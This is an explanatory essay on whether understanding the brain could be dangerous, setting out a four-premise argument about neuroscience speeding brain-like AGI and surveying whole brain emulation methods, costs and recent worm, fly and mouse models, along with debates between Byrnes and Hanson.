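# Could understanding the brain be dangerous? Neuroscience and the creation of artificial minds

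## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Neuroscience is the study of the brain and the rest of the nervous system. It serves medicine and basic science, and has also given ideas to people who build artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers argue that a full understanding of the brain could be catastrophic, because people could use it to build artificial minds or use it against living people. Others answer that the knowledge accumulates slowly and in pieces, that AI no longer depends on it, or that some brain research would make AI safer. Much of the debate takes place on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and some of the main contributors came to neuroscience from other fields.

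The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, collected views on what society would gain from understanding the brain. Michele Basso of the University of California, Los Angeles pointed to the personal and economic toll of Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. Another contributor hoped for self-knowledge, since people rarely notice how much the brain does for them until some part of it fails. Anyone who wants to slow this research has to consider the patients who would wait longer for treatment.

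### Brains, and two ways of imitating them

Brains work through cells called neurons, which send brief electrical pulses and pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and these changes store much of what an animal learns. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, handles much of perception, language and planning. The hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain, helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and many reflexes. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who taught himself neuroscience to work on AI safety, argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that the cortex largely learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the innate drives behind all human motivation.

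The debate is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what people want or what is good. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whatever their goals. A discovery about the brain might help with either, so brain research is dual-use, meaning its results can be used for both good and harm.

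People could imitate a brain in two ways. A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Brain-like AGI would use the same kinds of learning method as the brain and learn from its own experience, without copying any particular person's brain. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (revised in 2024), Byrnes compares building it to the invention of the aeroplane, for which the Wright brothers studied soaring birds closely but did not copy their flapping. He expects AGI developers to leave out whatever features of the brain they can. They might well skip the cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, because some people born without one hold down jobs and live independently.

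### The argument in four premises

Different writers put the worry differently, but it comes down to four claims:

1. Understanding how a brain produces intelligence lets people build something that does the same.
2. The knowledge spreads beyond those who would use it well.
3. The minds that people build, or the knowledge itself, can cause very great harm.
4. The benefits do not outweigh that harm, and other developments do not make it irrelevant.

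If all four premises are true, some brain research does more harm than good. A critic needs to refute only one of them, and the usual counterarguments apply to different premises.

Premise 1 rests on the fact that human brains are physical objects that produce general intelligence, so at least one working design exists. Byrnes puts the chance that people will eventually build an AGI resembling the brain in the ways he cares about at well over half. Some investors are already funding brain-inspired AI. *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (Bloomberg, 2026) described fundraising talks by Flourish, a company that Thomas Reardon founded to develop energy-efficient AI. In June, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) put the sum raised at half a billion dollars. This funding shows interest in the approach, not that it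 will work, since investors back many ideas that fail. One objection to the premise is that the brain is too complicated for anyone to reverse-engineer, even in a century. Another is that intelligence needs a body and a society as well as a brain. Byrnes thinks a builder could supply a virtual or robot body if it turned out to matter.

The fullest recent defence of premise 2 is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. It argues that a finished emulation would be very good, because a person running as software could become more intelligent and help protect humanity from other AI, but that partial emulations produced along the way would be dangerous. These are programs, or the knowledge to write them, that reproduce some useful part of how a brain works, such as an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. Scientists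 will produce them because some parts of the brain are far easier to reach, record or model than others, and so will be reproduced long before the rest. AI developers are better placed than neuroscientists to find uses for partial emulations, and have every incentive to do so. On this account, solving between 5% and 95% of the problems makes the world more dangerous, and a project is much more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

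Secrecy would not help much, in the writer's view. A secret project would have to stay secret for many years, while staff who knew its methods came and went. Knowing that something is possible also helps anyone else who wants to try it. Data could also spread in more ordinary ways. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (2026) announces a talk by Michael Bain, Allan McCay and Avinash Singh on the idea that advanced neurotechnology, meaning devices that connect with the nervous system, will produce more brain data and so better brain models, which AI researchers could use.

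The writer's impression is that little has spread so far, because neuroscience has not advanced enough to produce much worth taking. That may be right, but it makes premise 2 hard to test, because we would also expect few transfers if knowledge about brains were hard to turn into software. The writer also concedes that ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to yield dangerous partial emulations any time soon. This narrows the argument considerably, so that it applies to projects that set out to reproduce the brain's intelligence and hardly at all to a laboratory studying Parkinson's disease.

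Proposals for selective publication challenge premise 2, because they assume that researchers can release the helpful findings and hold back the rest. The claim that some kinds of brain research reveal little to AI developers also challenges it. A commenter who mostly agreed with *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* made an exception for connectomics, which maps all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Some connectomics projects were among the work the commenter was most enthusiastic about.

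Premise 3 covers several kinds of harm. Byrnes worries about an AGI that learns as capably as a person but cares nothing for people, because nobody yet knows what drives to write into it. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, adds in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that digital people would not age or die, so they could lock in one set of values, or a totalitarian government, for a very long time. The profile also warns that building such minds might create beings that can suffer. Other harms do not require an artificial mind. The World Economic Forum (2016) expected a finer understanding of the brain to bring finer control over thinking, behaviour and personality. It asked readers to imagine thousands of microscopic implants monitoring and influencing activity throughout a person's brain. This openly speculative scenario illustrates a possible use but does not show that it is feasible.

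The argument from slow progress mainly addresses this point. As 80,000 Hours points out, researchers will probably emulate a roundworm before they emulate a human being, which would give society some warning and time to adapt. But according to the 2026 post, gradual progress is also dangerous, because it lets useful pieces come out before anyone has a whole human mind. Warning helps a lot against the harms of a finished emulation, but rather less against an AI company that quietly picks up one good idea.

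Another objection to premise 3 is that a copied brain might keep human motives, and people have long experience of understanding one another. 80,000 Hours gives this some weight, but notes that humans can be selfish and cruel and that living as software might change them. The objection is much weaker for brain-like AGI, which Byrnes expects to have radically nonhuman motivations by default, even if it learns the way a human does.

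Premise 4 involves two comparisons, the first with the benefits of brain research, which include safer AI as well as medicine. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, treats long-term AI safety as a problem for many disciplines and discusses what a neuroscientist could do about it. The second comparison is with everything else happening in AI. If developers reach dangerous systems another way first, brain research adds little to the risk. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. That conclusion is about finished emulations, so it leaves open whether a few learning methods borrowed from the brain could improve purpose-built AI.

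Byrnes rejects the idea that current methods will be enough. He writes that large language models fall far short of founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help, whereas people do this without any outside intelligence to guide them. He guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says it could be sooner or later. The two replies to premise 4 are in some tension. The less future AI resembles a brain, the less reason there is to fear neuroscience, but also the less reason to expect that studying human kindness, for example, will show anyone how to build a kind machine.

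### Three meanings of "understanding the brain"

"Understanding" in premise 1 could mean at least three things. A scientist might have a full map of a brain, including every neuron and synapse. She might be able to predict what its neurons will do next from what they are doing now. Or she might know how it learns, meaning the rules by which experience changes its connections.

City traffic shows how someone can have one of these without the others. A street map can include every lane and junction without showing where the jams will be at five o'clock. A phone app can forecast the jams from past records even if nothing in it explains why people drive where they do. And someone might know the rule that drivers follow, which could be as simple as trying a road, remembering how long it took and favouring the quicker one next time. That person could fill the streets of an invented city with realistic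 traffic, but could not predict whether a particular bridge in a real city will be blocked tonight, because that depends on the city's streets and on what thousands of drivers have already experienced.

The same separation appears in neural networks, computer programs made of many simple connected units. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose wiring keeps its activity within six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe the state of the whole network. By recording the network while it runs on random noise, an analyst can work out those dimensions and how the activity moves through them, and so predict the activity without a map of the wiring. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which a researcher knows every connection in an artificial network, the activity of every neuron,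 the training rule and every training example, but still has to ask what would count as understanding the network.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) take this further in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. After training, the network consists of millions of numerical weights, and nobody can explain in plain terms how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. They suggest this is because some knowledge cannot be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, yet a player who follows three rules cannot be beaten. For Go, there is no known short summary of what makes a position good, and a network that plays it well has to store the game's complexity in its weights. An adult's knowledge of the world is presumably even harder to compress, because it includes facts about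 balloons and tens of thousands of other kinds of object, and these facts do not follow from any general law.

Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the rules by which a brain develops and learns are much easier to understand than the connections those rules produce, because the human genome holds at most 6 billion bits (about 750 megabytes), and much of this is redundant or has nothing to do with the brain. They advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works. They also observe that a finished network is of little use beyond the task it already performs, whereas someone who knows how to train one can make new and different networks.

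Lillicrap and Kording were writing about research strategy, but their advice bears directly on the danger. If they are right, the part of brain science that researchers are most likely to work out is also the part that someone building an artificial mind would most want, and it may be short enough to write down in a few pages and send to a colleague. That would strengthen both premise 1 and premise 2. But the argument relies on an analogy with artificial networks, and they allow that real brains may have features, such as a strong division into modules, that make them easier to understand than the networks are.

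Some AI researchers have asked for much the same thing. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023), from a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, holds that general principles are the most valuable thing AI can take from the brain at present. It offers six, which are still far from a design for a mind. One is sparse coding, in which only a few neurons are active at a time to represent something.

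The routes to harm require different kinds of understanding. Building brain-like AGI requires knowing the brain's learning principles, but not a map of any particular person's brain. Manipulating a living person requires some ability to predict and influence that person's brain, and might not require a theory of learning. Emulation requires the most understanding. As the 2026 post on emulation points out, a program built only from a map and a good model of electrical activity might behave like its original for 30 seconds but fail over ten hours, because it couldn't form new concepts or long-term memories. Most of the feared outcomes require much less than a full understanding of the brain.

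### An early statement of the worry

Some of these doubts were stated plainly on LessWrong when GPT-3 was still a standard example of a large language model. *Brain enthusiasts in AI Safety*, a guide signed by Sam and Jan, encouraged students of neuroscience and cognitive science to consider working on AI safety. It gave a pessimistic and an optimistic account of what they could contribute, and mildly favored the optimistic one. Sam then wrote a shorter post about an argument the two had left out because it rested on many speculative assumptions, though it had still made them unsure about the whole topic. The argument was that if AGI may turn out to resemble the brain, safety researchers should study the brain now to learn what to expect.

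Sam worried that the same study might bring AGI closer. Work on motivation, values or social instincts could as easily help someone build a more capable machine as a safe one. Since more people could use such findings for capabilities than for safety, the net effect might be bad even if every researcher meant well. Sam said the post was not rigorously researched and asked for other people's views, so it is better read as a clear statement of a problem than as a case for any answer.

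It left several questions open. Should people stop translating neuroscience into terms that AI researchers can use? Do any projects in the field only reduce risk? How much is a better picture of future AGI worth if producing it speeds up AGI development? Sam also wondered which features of the human brain any intelligent system would have to share, and which ones people would have to add deliberately. A feature that every AGI ends up with is worth studying early, because safety researchers will have to deal with it whether or not neuroscientists describe it first.

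One reader drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if AGI is going to be brain-like, safety researchers should understand it before mainstream researchers do. The reader added that a person who found something useful for capabilities could choose not to explain how to use it, or tell only colleagues in safety. The 2026 post on emulation is much more pessimistic about that plan. Its writer thinks that what such a group learns about AGI tends to get out, and that a group closed enough to prevent this would be too small and isolated to solve alignment alone.

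## Copying a brain into a computer

Emulation is the most literal way to turn knowledge of the brain into an artificial mind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means that works, while an emulation produces them through the same chain of causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably produce a made-up answer, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or lack it.

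### From tissue to a working model

Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, because they cannot work out how each cell behaves from the wiring alone. Electrodes can time single pulses to the millisecond but record from a few thousand cells at most. Researchers can also alter neurons genetically so that they glow when active, and film them through a microscope. This method has recorded about a million neurons at once in mice, though usually too slowly to separate one pulse from the next. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of a roundworm. Most recordings last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head held still, and they include only the neural activity that occurred during what the animal did in that time.

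Mapping the wiring destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, which they photograph with an electron microscope. The images are sharp enough to show individual synapses, but they reveal little about the tissue's chemistry. They do not show which receptors a synapse uses, or how many ion channels (pores that let electric charge through the membrane) a neuron has. Gap junctions, which join two neurons electrically, are also easy to miss.

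Expansion microscopy recovers some of the chemistry. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies swells the tissue to up to twenty times its original size. An ordinary light microscope can then resolve synapses, and fluorescent dyes can mark particular proteins. X-rays from a particle accelerator would be faster. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a discussion on LessWrong, cites an estimate that scanning a whole human brain this way would take about a year. But X-ray imaging can distinguish very few labels, so most of the chemistry would again be lost.

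Software then follows each neuron from one image to the next. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, and people have to find and fix these mistakes. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. Any mistakes they miss become false connections or gaps in the model.

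The hardest step is working out what each cell and synapse does. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but, as Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, not the strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of the neurons. Modellers take these values from earlier experiments, fit them to recordings or guess.

It is still unclear how much of this detail matters. In the LessWrong discussion, the researcher known as davidad set out the usual argument for ignoring most of it. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster, which leaves chemicals too little time to drift much further than across a synapse. Everything else must therefore be electrical, and voltage differences in living tissue exist only across membranes. By this argument, a copy needs only the membranes and synapses. But davidad added that membranes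 differ in the proteins they contain, and that a scan would have to measure the density of perhaps dozens of kinds. He thought it about 70% likely that these proteins would be an obstacle, and about 30% likely that glia, the brain's other main type of cell, would be one. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung is more hopeful, and has suggested that the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron and that a cell's shape is enough to identify its type.

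To run the model, a computer has to update every neuron many times a second. The simplest common recipe is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs while its charge slowly drains away:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

Here V is the cell's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage, I the combined effect of its inputs and τ a measure of how slowly the charge leaks. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and V drops back. The more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the ion channels, often in several parts of each cell. Modellers usually leave out the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. Many also leave out lasting changes in synapses, so their models cannot learn.

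The model also needs a body, because what an animal senses depends on how it has just moved. *The embodied brain* (2026) describes two feedback loops. Modellers close the first by placing the circuit in a simulated body, and the second by placing that body in a world with things to sense. Researchers disagree about how accurate the body must be. A person's motor skills fit the length and weight of their limbs, and hormones affect mood and drive. But people who lose limbs or receive cochlear implants remain themselves.

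Finally, researchers have to check the result, and they have no agreed standard for doing so. One benchmark, ZAPBench, gives a program 10 seconds of activity from a zebrafish brain and scores its prediction of the next 30. Another proposal is to put a virtual animal in unfamiliar surroundings and see whether anyone can tell its behaviour from a real animal's. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2008 roadmap shaped the field, suggested accepting any error smaller than the brain's own variation from one trial to the next. Schons expects researchers to build the first emulations by combining data from many brains, which would produce a generic mind without any one person's memories.

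### Storage and computing power

The wiring of a human brain would take up surprisingly little computer storage. If there are 170 trillion synapses and each one needs 100 bits, the total is 17,000 trillion bits, or roughly 2 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). It takes 37 bits to pick out one neuron among 86 billion, so naming the two neurons that a synapse joins uses 74 of the 100 bits and leaves 26 for the synapse's strength and type.

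The images would take up over a million times as much storage as the wiring. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre of tissue contains a million billion three-dimensional pixels. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at two bytes per pixel the images come to 2.4 zettabytes. Researchers could discard nearly all of this after tracing the neurons, but only if they knew that nothing they discarded would matter later.

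Estimates of the computing power needed to run a brain on a computer depend almost entirely on how much biological detail the program includes. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, with storage from 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 10²⁸ bits. The supercomputer El Capitan, which performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, could run about 1,700 brains at the low end, while a single brain at the high end would require more than 500 billion such machines.

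Zanichelli and colleagues narrow the range by choosing two fairly simple designs, one with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and one with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons in five parts. The report and its web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, give these figures:

| | Roundworm | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 300 | about 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
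| Images at 10 nanometres | 4–12 terabytes (whole body) | 80 terabytes | about 1 exabyte | 2–2.8 zettabytes |
| Memory to run the model | fits on one graphics chip | fits on one graphics chip | 1–2 terabytes | 1–3 petabytes |
| Operations per second | within reach of one graphics chip | within reach of one graphics chip | 5–10 × 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁹ |

These numbers are rough. The report's main text gives only about 10¹⁴ operations per second for simulating a mouse brain, at most a fiftieth of the figure in the web summary. Neither design can form lasting memories, and a more realistic one might divide each neuron into hundreds of parts. Still, some clusters built for AI can in theory exceed 10²⁰ operations per second, so processing speed is no longer the obstacle for a simple model of human size. Moving the data is harder. Over the past two decades, processor speed has tripled every two years,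 while the speed of the links between processors has grown by a factor of only 1.4 every two years.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a network of 86 billion simulated neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed, mostly because the chips were waiting for messages from one another, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate. Because the team had no human connectome, they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than in a human brain. The run showed that a computer can handle a network of that size, but the network was not a copy of a brain. Simulating a small animal's brain takes very little hardware. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons running on a single reprogrammable chip.

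### Worms, flies, fish and mice

Sceptics usually start with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986. They had spent about 15 years on the work, tracing neurons by hand and combining sections from five worms. Forty years later, no program reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the neurons in fine detail and steers a virtual body towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag.

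The worm's wiring map turned out to be a poor guide to how signals travel between its neurons. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the routes that the map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included them. Even two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections.

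Schons thinks critics read too much into the delay in emulating the worm. Much of that delay is because the worm twists and swings its head so fast that researchers struggle to keep track of its neurons, and some larger animals are easier to record. This gives little reason for optimism about human emulation, though, because nobody has a way to record every neuron in a large brain either.

Work on the fruit fly has gone much better. The FlyWire project mapped about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses in an adult female's brain, with 33 person-years of proofreading. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used each neuron's predicted chemical transmitter to determine whether it excites or inhibits its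 targets. They tuned only one number, a scale factor for all the synapses, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors drove a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum. The model's predictions about feeding and grooming then matched experiments in 91% of 164 comparisons. But its neurons stayed silent until stimulated, and it had no body and could not learn.

This year, many people have tried to add the body. In March, a startup called Eon Systems, in which Shiu holds shares, said that it had connected a whole fly brain to a virtual fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model rested on Shiu's published work and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. After the release of a connectome that covered a male fly's brain and nerve cord (the equivalent of a spinal cord), people posted videos of fly brains playing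 computer games. Mineault looked at the code behind several and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been trained on one song and made little use of what it saw. Others put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, which could have learned the task with almost any wiring underneath. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) takes a related approach, building the connectome into the design of a controller for a simulated body.

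Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided that problem by training nothing. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord and kept every parameter at its value in Shiu's model. Before adding a body, they stimulated 15 pathways whose functions biologists already knew, having set the pass criteria in advance. Seven of the 15 passed. Sugar sensors, for instance, activated the neuron that extends the mouthparts, and bitter sensors suppressed it. Pathways tended to work if they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input. The escape-jump pathway did not pass at first because the neuron that triggers the jump reaches the jumping muscle partly through gap junctions, which the map lacks. It worked once the team added them by hand.

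They then put the network in a simulated body and released it in nine arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls. Twenty simulated flies reached 95% of the sources. When the team shuffled the wiring but kept the number and type of each neuron's connections, the figure fell to 18%. It was 2% when they replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off. These are good controls, and they show that the particular wiring matters.

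However, the simulated fly also relied on two fixed rules that link the network to its body. One converts smells and approaching objects into neural activity, and the other converts the activity of leg neurons into steps. The second rule also takes the direction of each turn partly from the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. The network therefore does not control the legs muscle by muscle, and some of the steering comes from the researchers' choice of which neurons to read. Stronger activity in the legs on one side turned the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

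Larval zebrafish may soon provide a better test, because researchers can record activity across nearly the whole brain and then map the same brain's wiring. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus filmed more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours, at roughly one frame per second, and then scanned its tissue with an electron microscope. They expected to finish the connectome in 2026, but Schons reported early that year that proofreading was still under way. With both sets of data, modellers could check directly how well wiring predicts activity in a vertebrate.

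Researchers have so far mapped and modelled only parts of the mouse brain. The MICrONS project recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, about 0.2% of the brain. The map contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. In May 2026, the Allen Institute gave an example of a computer model of mouse brain tissue, which covered one column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons.

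### What a connectome costs

The first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million in total. Recent work on small animals costs about $100 per neuron. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so its connectome would cost $7 billion even at that price, and mouse neurons take far longer to trace.

*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity Wellcome, estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain by hand might take about 100,000 person-years. According to Schons, Wellcome expected imaging to cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for five years, and proofreading to cost $7–21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years. Since then, PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, has cut human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would reduce 100,000 person-years to about 1,250. E11 Bio, a non-profit,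 gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins so that software can tell neighbours apart by colour. Schons believes such methods could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in his essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the longer report of the same name, projects that mapping a brain's wiring will cost around $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost about $86 billion. The price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron to bring the total down to $1 billion. Recording activity as well as wiring in the same animal costs much more. The summary identifies a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. Light cannot reach deep enough into even a mouse's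 brain to film all of it. For large brains, researchers will have to predict what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

### Copying without understanding

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people can copy a brain without knowing how it thinks. A brain's main job is to turn incoming signals into outgoing ones and into changes in its own state. Evolution had to make this process reliable, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from the cell's other processes. Artificial ears and eyes already work because engineers needed to reproduce only the signals. Brain cells are small and made of ordinary chemicals, so scientists will eventually learn how each kind processes its inputs. Since the brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, a program that models every cell accurately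 will also model the whole brain accurately.

Byrnes quotes this argument in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) and disagrees with it. The program Hanson describes would be a vast list of neurons, each with its measured properties and connections, and nobody could read it. Byrnes expects a working emulation to look more like ordinary machine-learning software, with parts that people understand and have named, plus huge tables of numbers from a scan of one person's brain.

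His first example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that control the flow of milk during breastfeeding. Every few minutes they fire together and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin. This behaviour is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to explain it from the properties of the cells, because the neurons coordinate partly by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. These researchers had unusually accessible cells and knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce. Someone who copies a brain without understanding it has neither advantage for most of its circuits.

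In the second example, an animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food in future, but it does not learn this if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. In one region of the cortex, a new taste starts two chemical processes that last about three and eight hours, and these seem to keep the memory of the taste available to be linked with sickness. Researchers who tested such neurons for only a few seconds at a time would find their behaviour baffling. The example also reveals a gap in davidad's argument from reaction times, which shows that slow chemistry cannot carry a fast thought but not that it has no effect on what the person thinks hours later.

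Byrnes's third point concerns gene expression, the process by which a cell switches its genes on and off. He believes people learn mainly through changes at synapses, but neurons can also store some information in the cell nucleus, which a map of the wiring would not include. If the finished program behaved wrongly, its builders would not know whether the cause was gene expression or something else they had never measured. If they knew what each circuit was for, they could tell which omissions mattered and perhaps work around them.

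Hanson could accept all three examples. He gives science up to a millennium to learn how brain cells handle signals, and researchers either did eventually find the mechanism in each example or could find it. Byrnes's argument, though, is about the amount of work. Copying without understanding looks attractive if the brain has a few kinds of component arranged in countless different circuits. Byrnes suspects the brain has about as many odd components as circuits to understand. He estimates that there are at most a few thousand circuits, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify the brain and the rest of the body.

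The fly experiments provide some evidence for each side. Minnick's network navigated to odours without being given instructions for doing so, roughly as Hanson would predict. But when the team first presented an odour, 68% of the main cells in the mushroom body fired, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. The team brought the activity into the normal range by cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. They could tell that something was wrong, and when they had fixed it, because other biologists had already measured normal activity in real flies. No such measurements exist for most circuits in the human brain. The method may also work better in flies than in mammals, since Mineault notes that inherited wiring drives much of what a fly does, while learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex.

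The two kinds of program pose very different risks. Byrnes says he would like Hanson to be right. An unreadable file that could run a kind, clever person, and that broke whenever anyone altered it, would be a great help to AI safety, because people could run many fast copies and ask them to work on alignment. A readable program could do the same, but its owner could also give it ten times as much cortex, or replace its human drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price. Byrnes thinks that by learning to copy a person in the only practical way, people would also learn how to build minds that are nothing like a person. Both routes start with a human connectome, and he supports making one.

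A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested avoiding the cell-by-cell work altogether through "lo-fi uploading", an idea named and proposed by a workshop group. If researchers collect enough data on a system's inputs and behavior, a neural network trained on that data will recover some of the structure that produced it. For a mouse, they would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, build a detailed virtual copy of the room and the animal's body, and train a network until the virtual mouse behaved like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. Neuroscience would help researchers choose the network's design, but they wouldn't have to explain each receptor.

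Parts of this already work. Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films, and it predicted how neurons would respond to new films. A core trained on eight mice also made new mice easier to model. In zebrafish, an early attempt to improve predictions with data from two other fish failed. For the worm, a network trained on recordings from 284 animals could predict about 20 time steps ahead. The results imply that reaching 180 steps would take about 8,400 worms. Slow processes such as taste aversion would be even harder to learn this way because they unfold over hours, and a month of recording contains only 720 hours, compared with 2.6 million seconds.

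As in the diary example, the result would also be a simulation, reliable in situations like those in its training data and uncertain elsewhere. That might not matter much for a virtual mouse, but it would for a copy of a trustworthy person. The copy might run at many times human speed, alongside thousands of duplicates, and no recording of the original would show how the person behaved in those conditions.

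## Building AI from the brain's learning methods

Engineers who want a brain-like mind could write their own program from the principles by which the brain learns. This would avoid the recording and scanning that make emulation so hard. Byrnes has described in detail what such a program would contain, and he thinks a small group could write it.

### Learning and steering

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they are useful before they learn anything. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised in 2026), he argues that the cortex's signals at first help the animal no more often than chance, like the outputs of a neural network with random weights. He thinks the same is true of the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions. These parts, which he calls the learning subsystem, make up about 90% of the human brain by volume. The hypothalamus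 and brainstem, which are useful from birth, form most of what he calls the steering subsystem.

Byrnes thinks genes supply the cortex's large-scale wiring, the rules by which its connections change, and settings such as how fast each area learns, but not its knowledge.

The steering subsystem contains many specific rules. *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised in 2026) compares it to the part of a company's tax software that attaches a particular form for customers in Texas. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. In mice, a brainstem circuit detects a dark shape growing overhead, which is probably a bird, and makes the animal run. Other rules produce rewards, which determine what the learning subsystem learns to pursue. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status, even though the cortex learns roughly the same way in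 both.

Suppose a one-year-old tastes a biscuit for the first time. Circuits in her brainstem respond to energy-rich food without any training, and they send out a reward. Her cortex has meanwhile been building a model of the kitchen, which includes a red tin that rattles before it opens. The reward strengthens her brain's response to whatever came just before it, so she starts to like the tin. In the simplest rule of this kind, her brain keeps an estimate V of how good the tin is. Each time the tin opens, V moves part of the way towards the reward r that she actually gets:

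new V = V + a(r − V)

If a biscuit is worth 1 and the learning rate a is ½, V rises from 0 to 0.5 after the first biscuit, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. If the tin is then empty, r − V is −0.875, and she is disappointed. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the activity of some neurons that release the chemical dopamine changes much as r − V does. Byrnes believes the brain uses a more elaborate method, not yet invented for AI, in which the child also uses her model of the kitchen to plan. She could then work out that dragging a chair to the shelf would let her reach the tin, even though her genes don't specify that behaviour.

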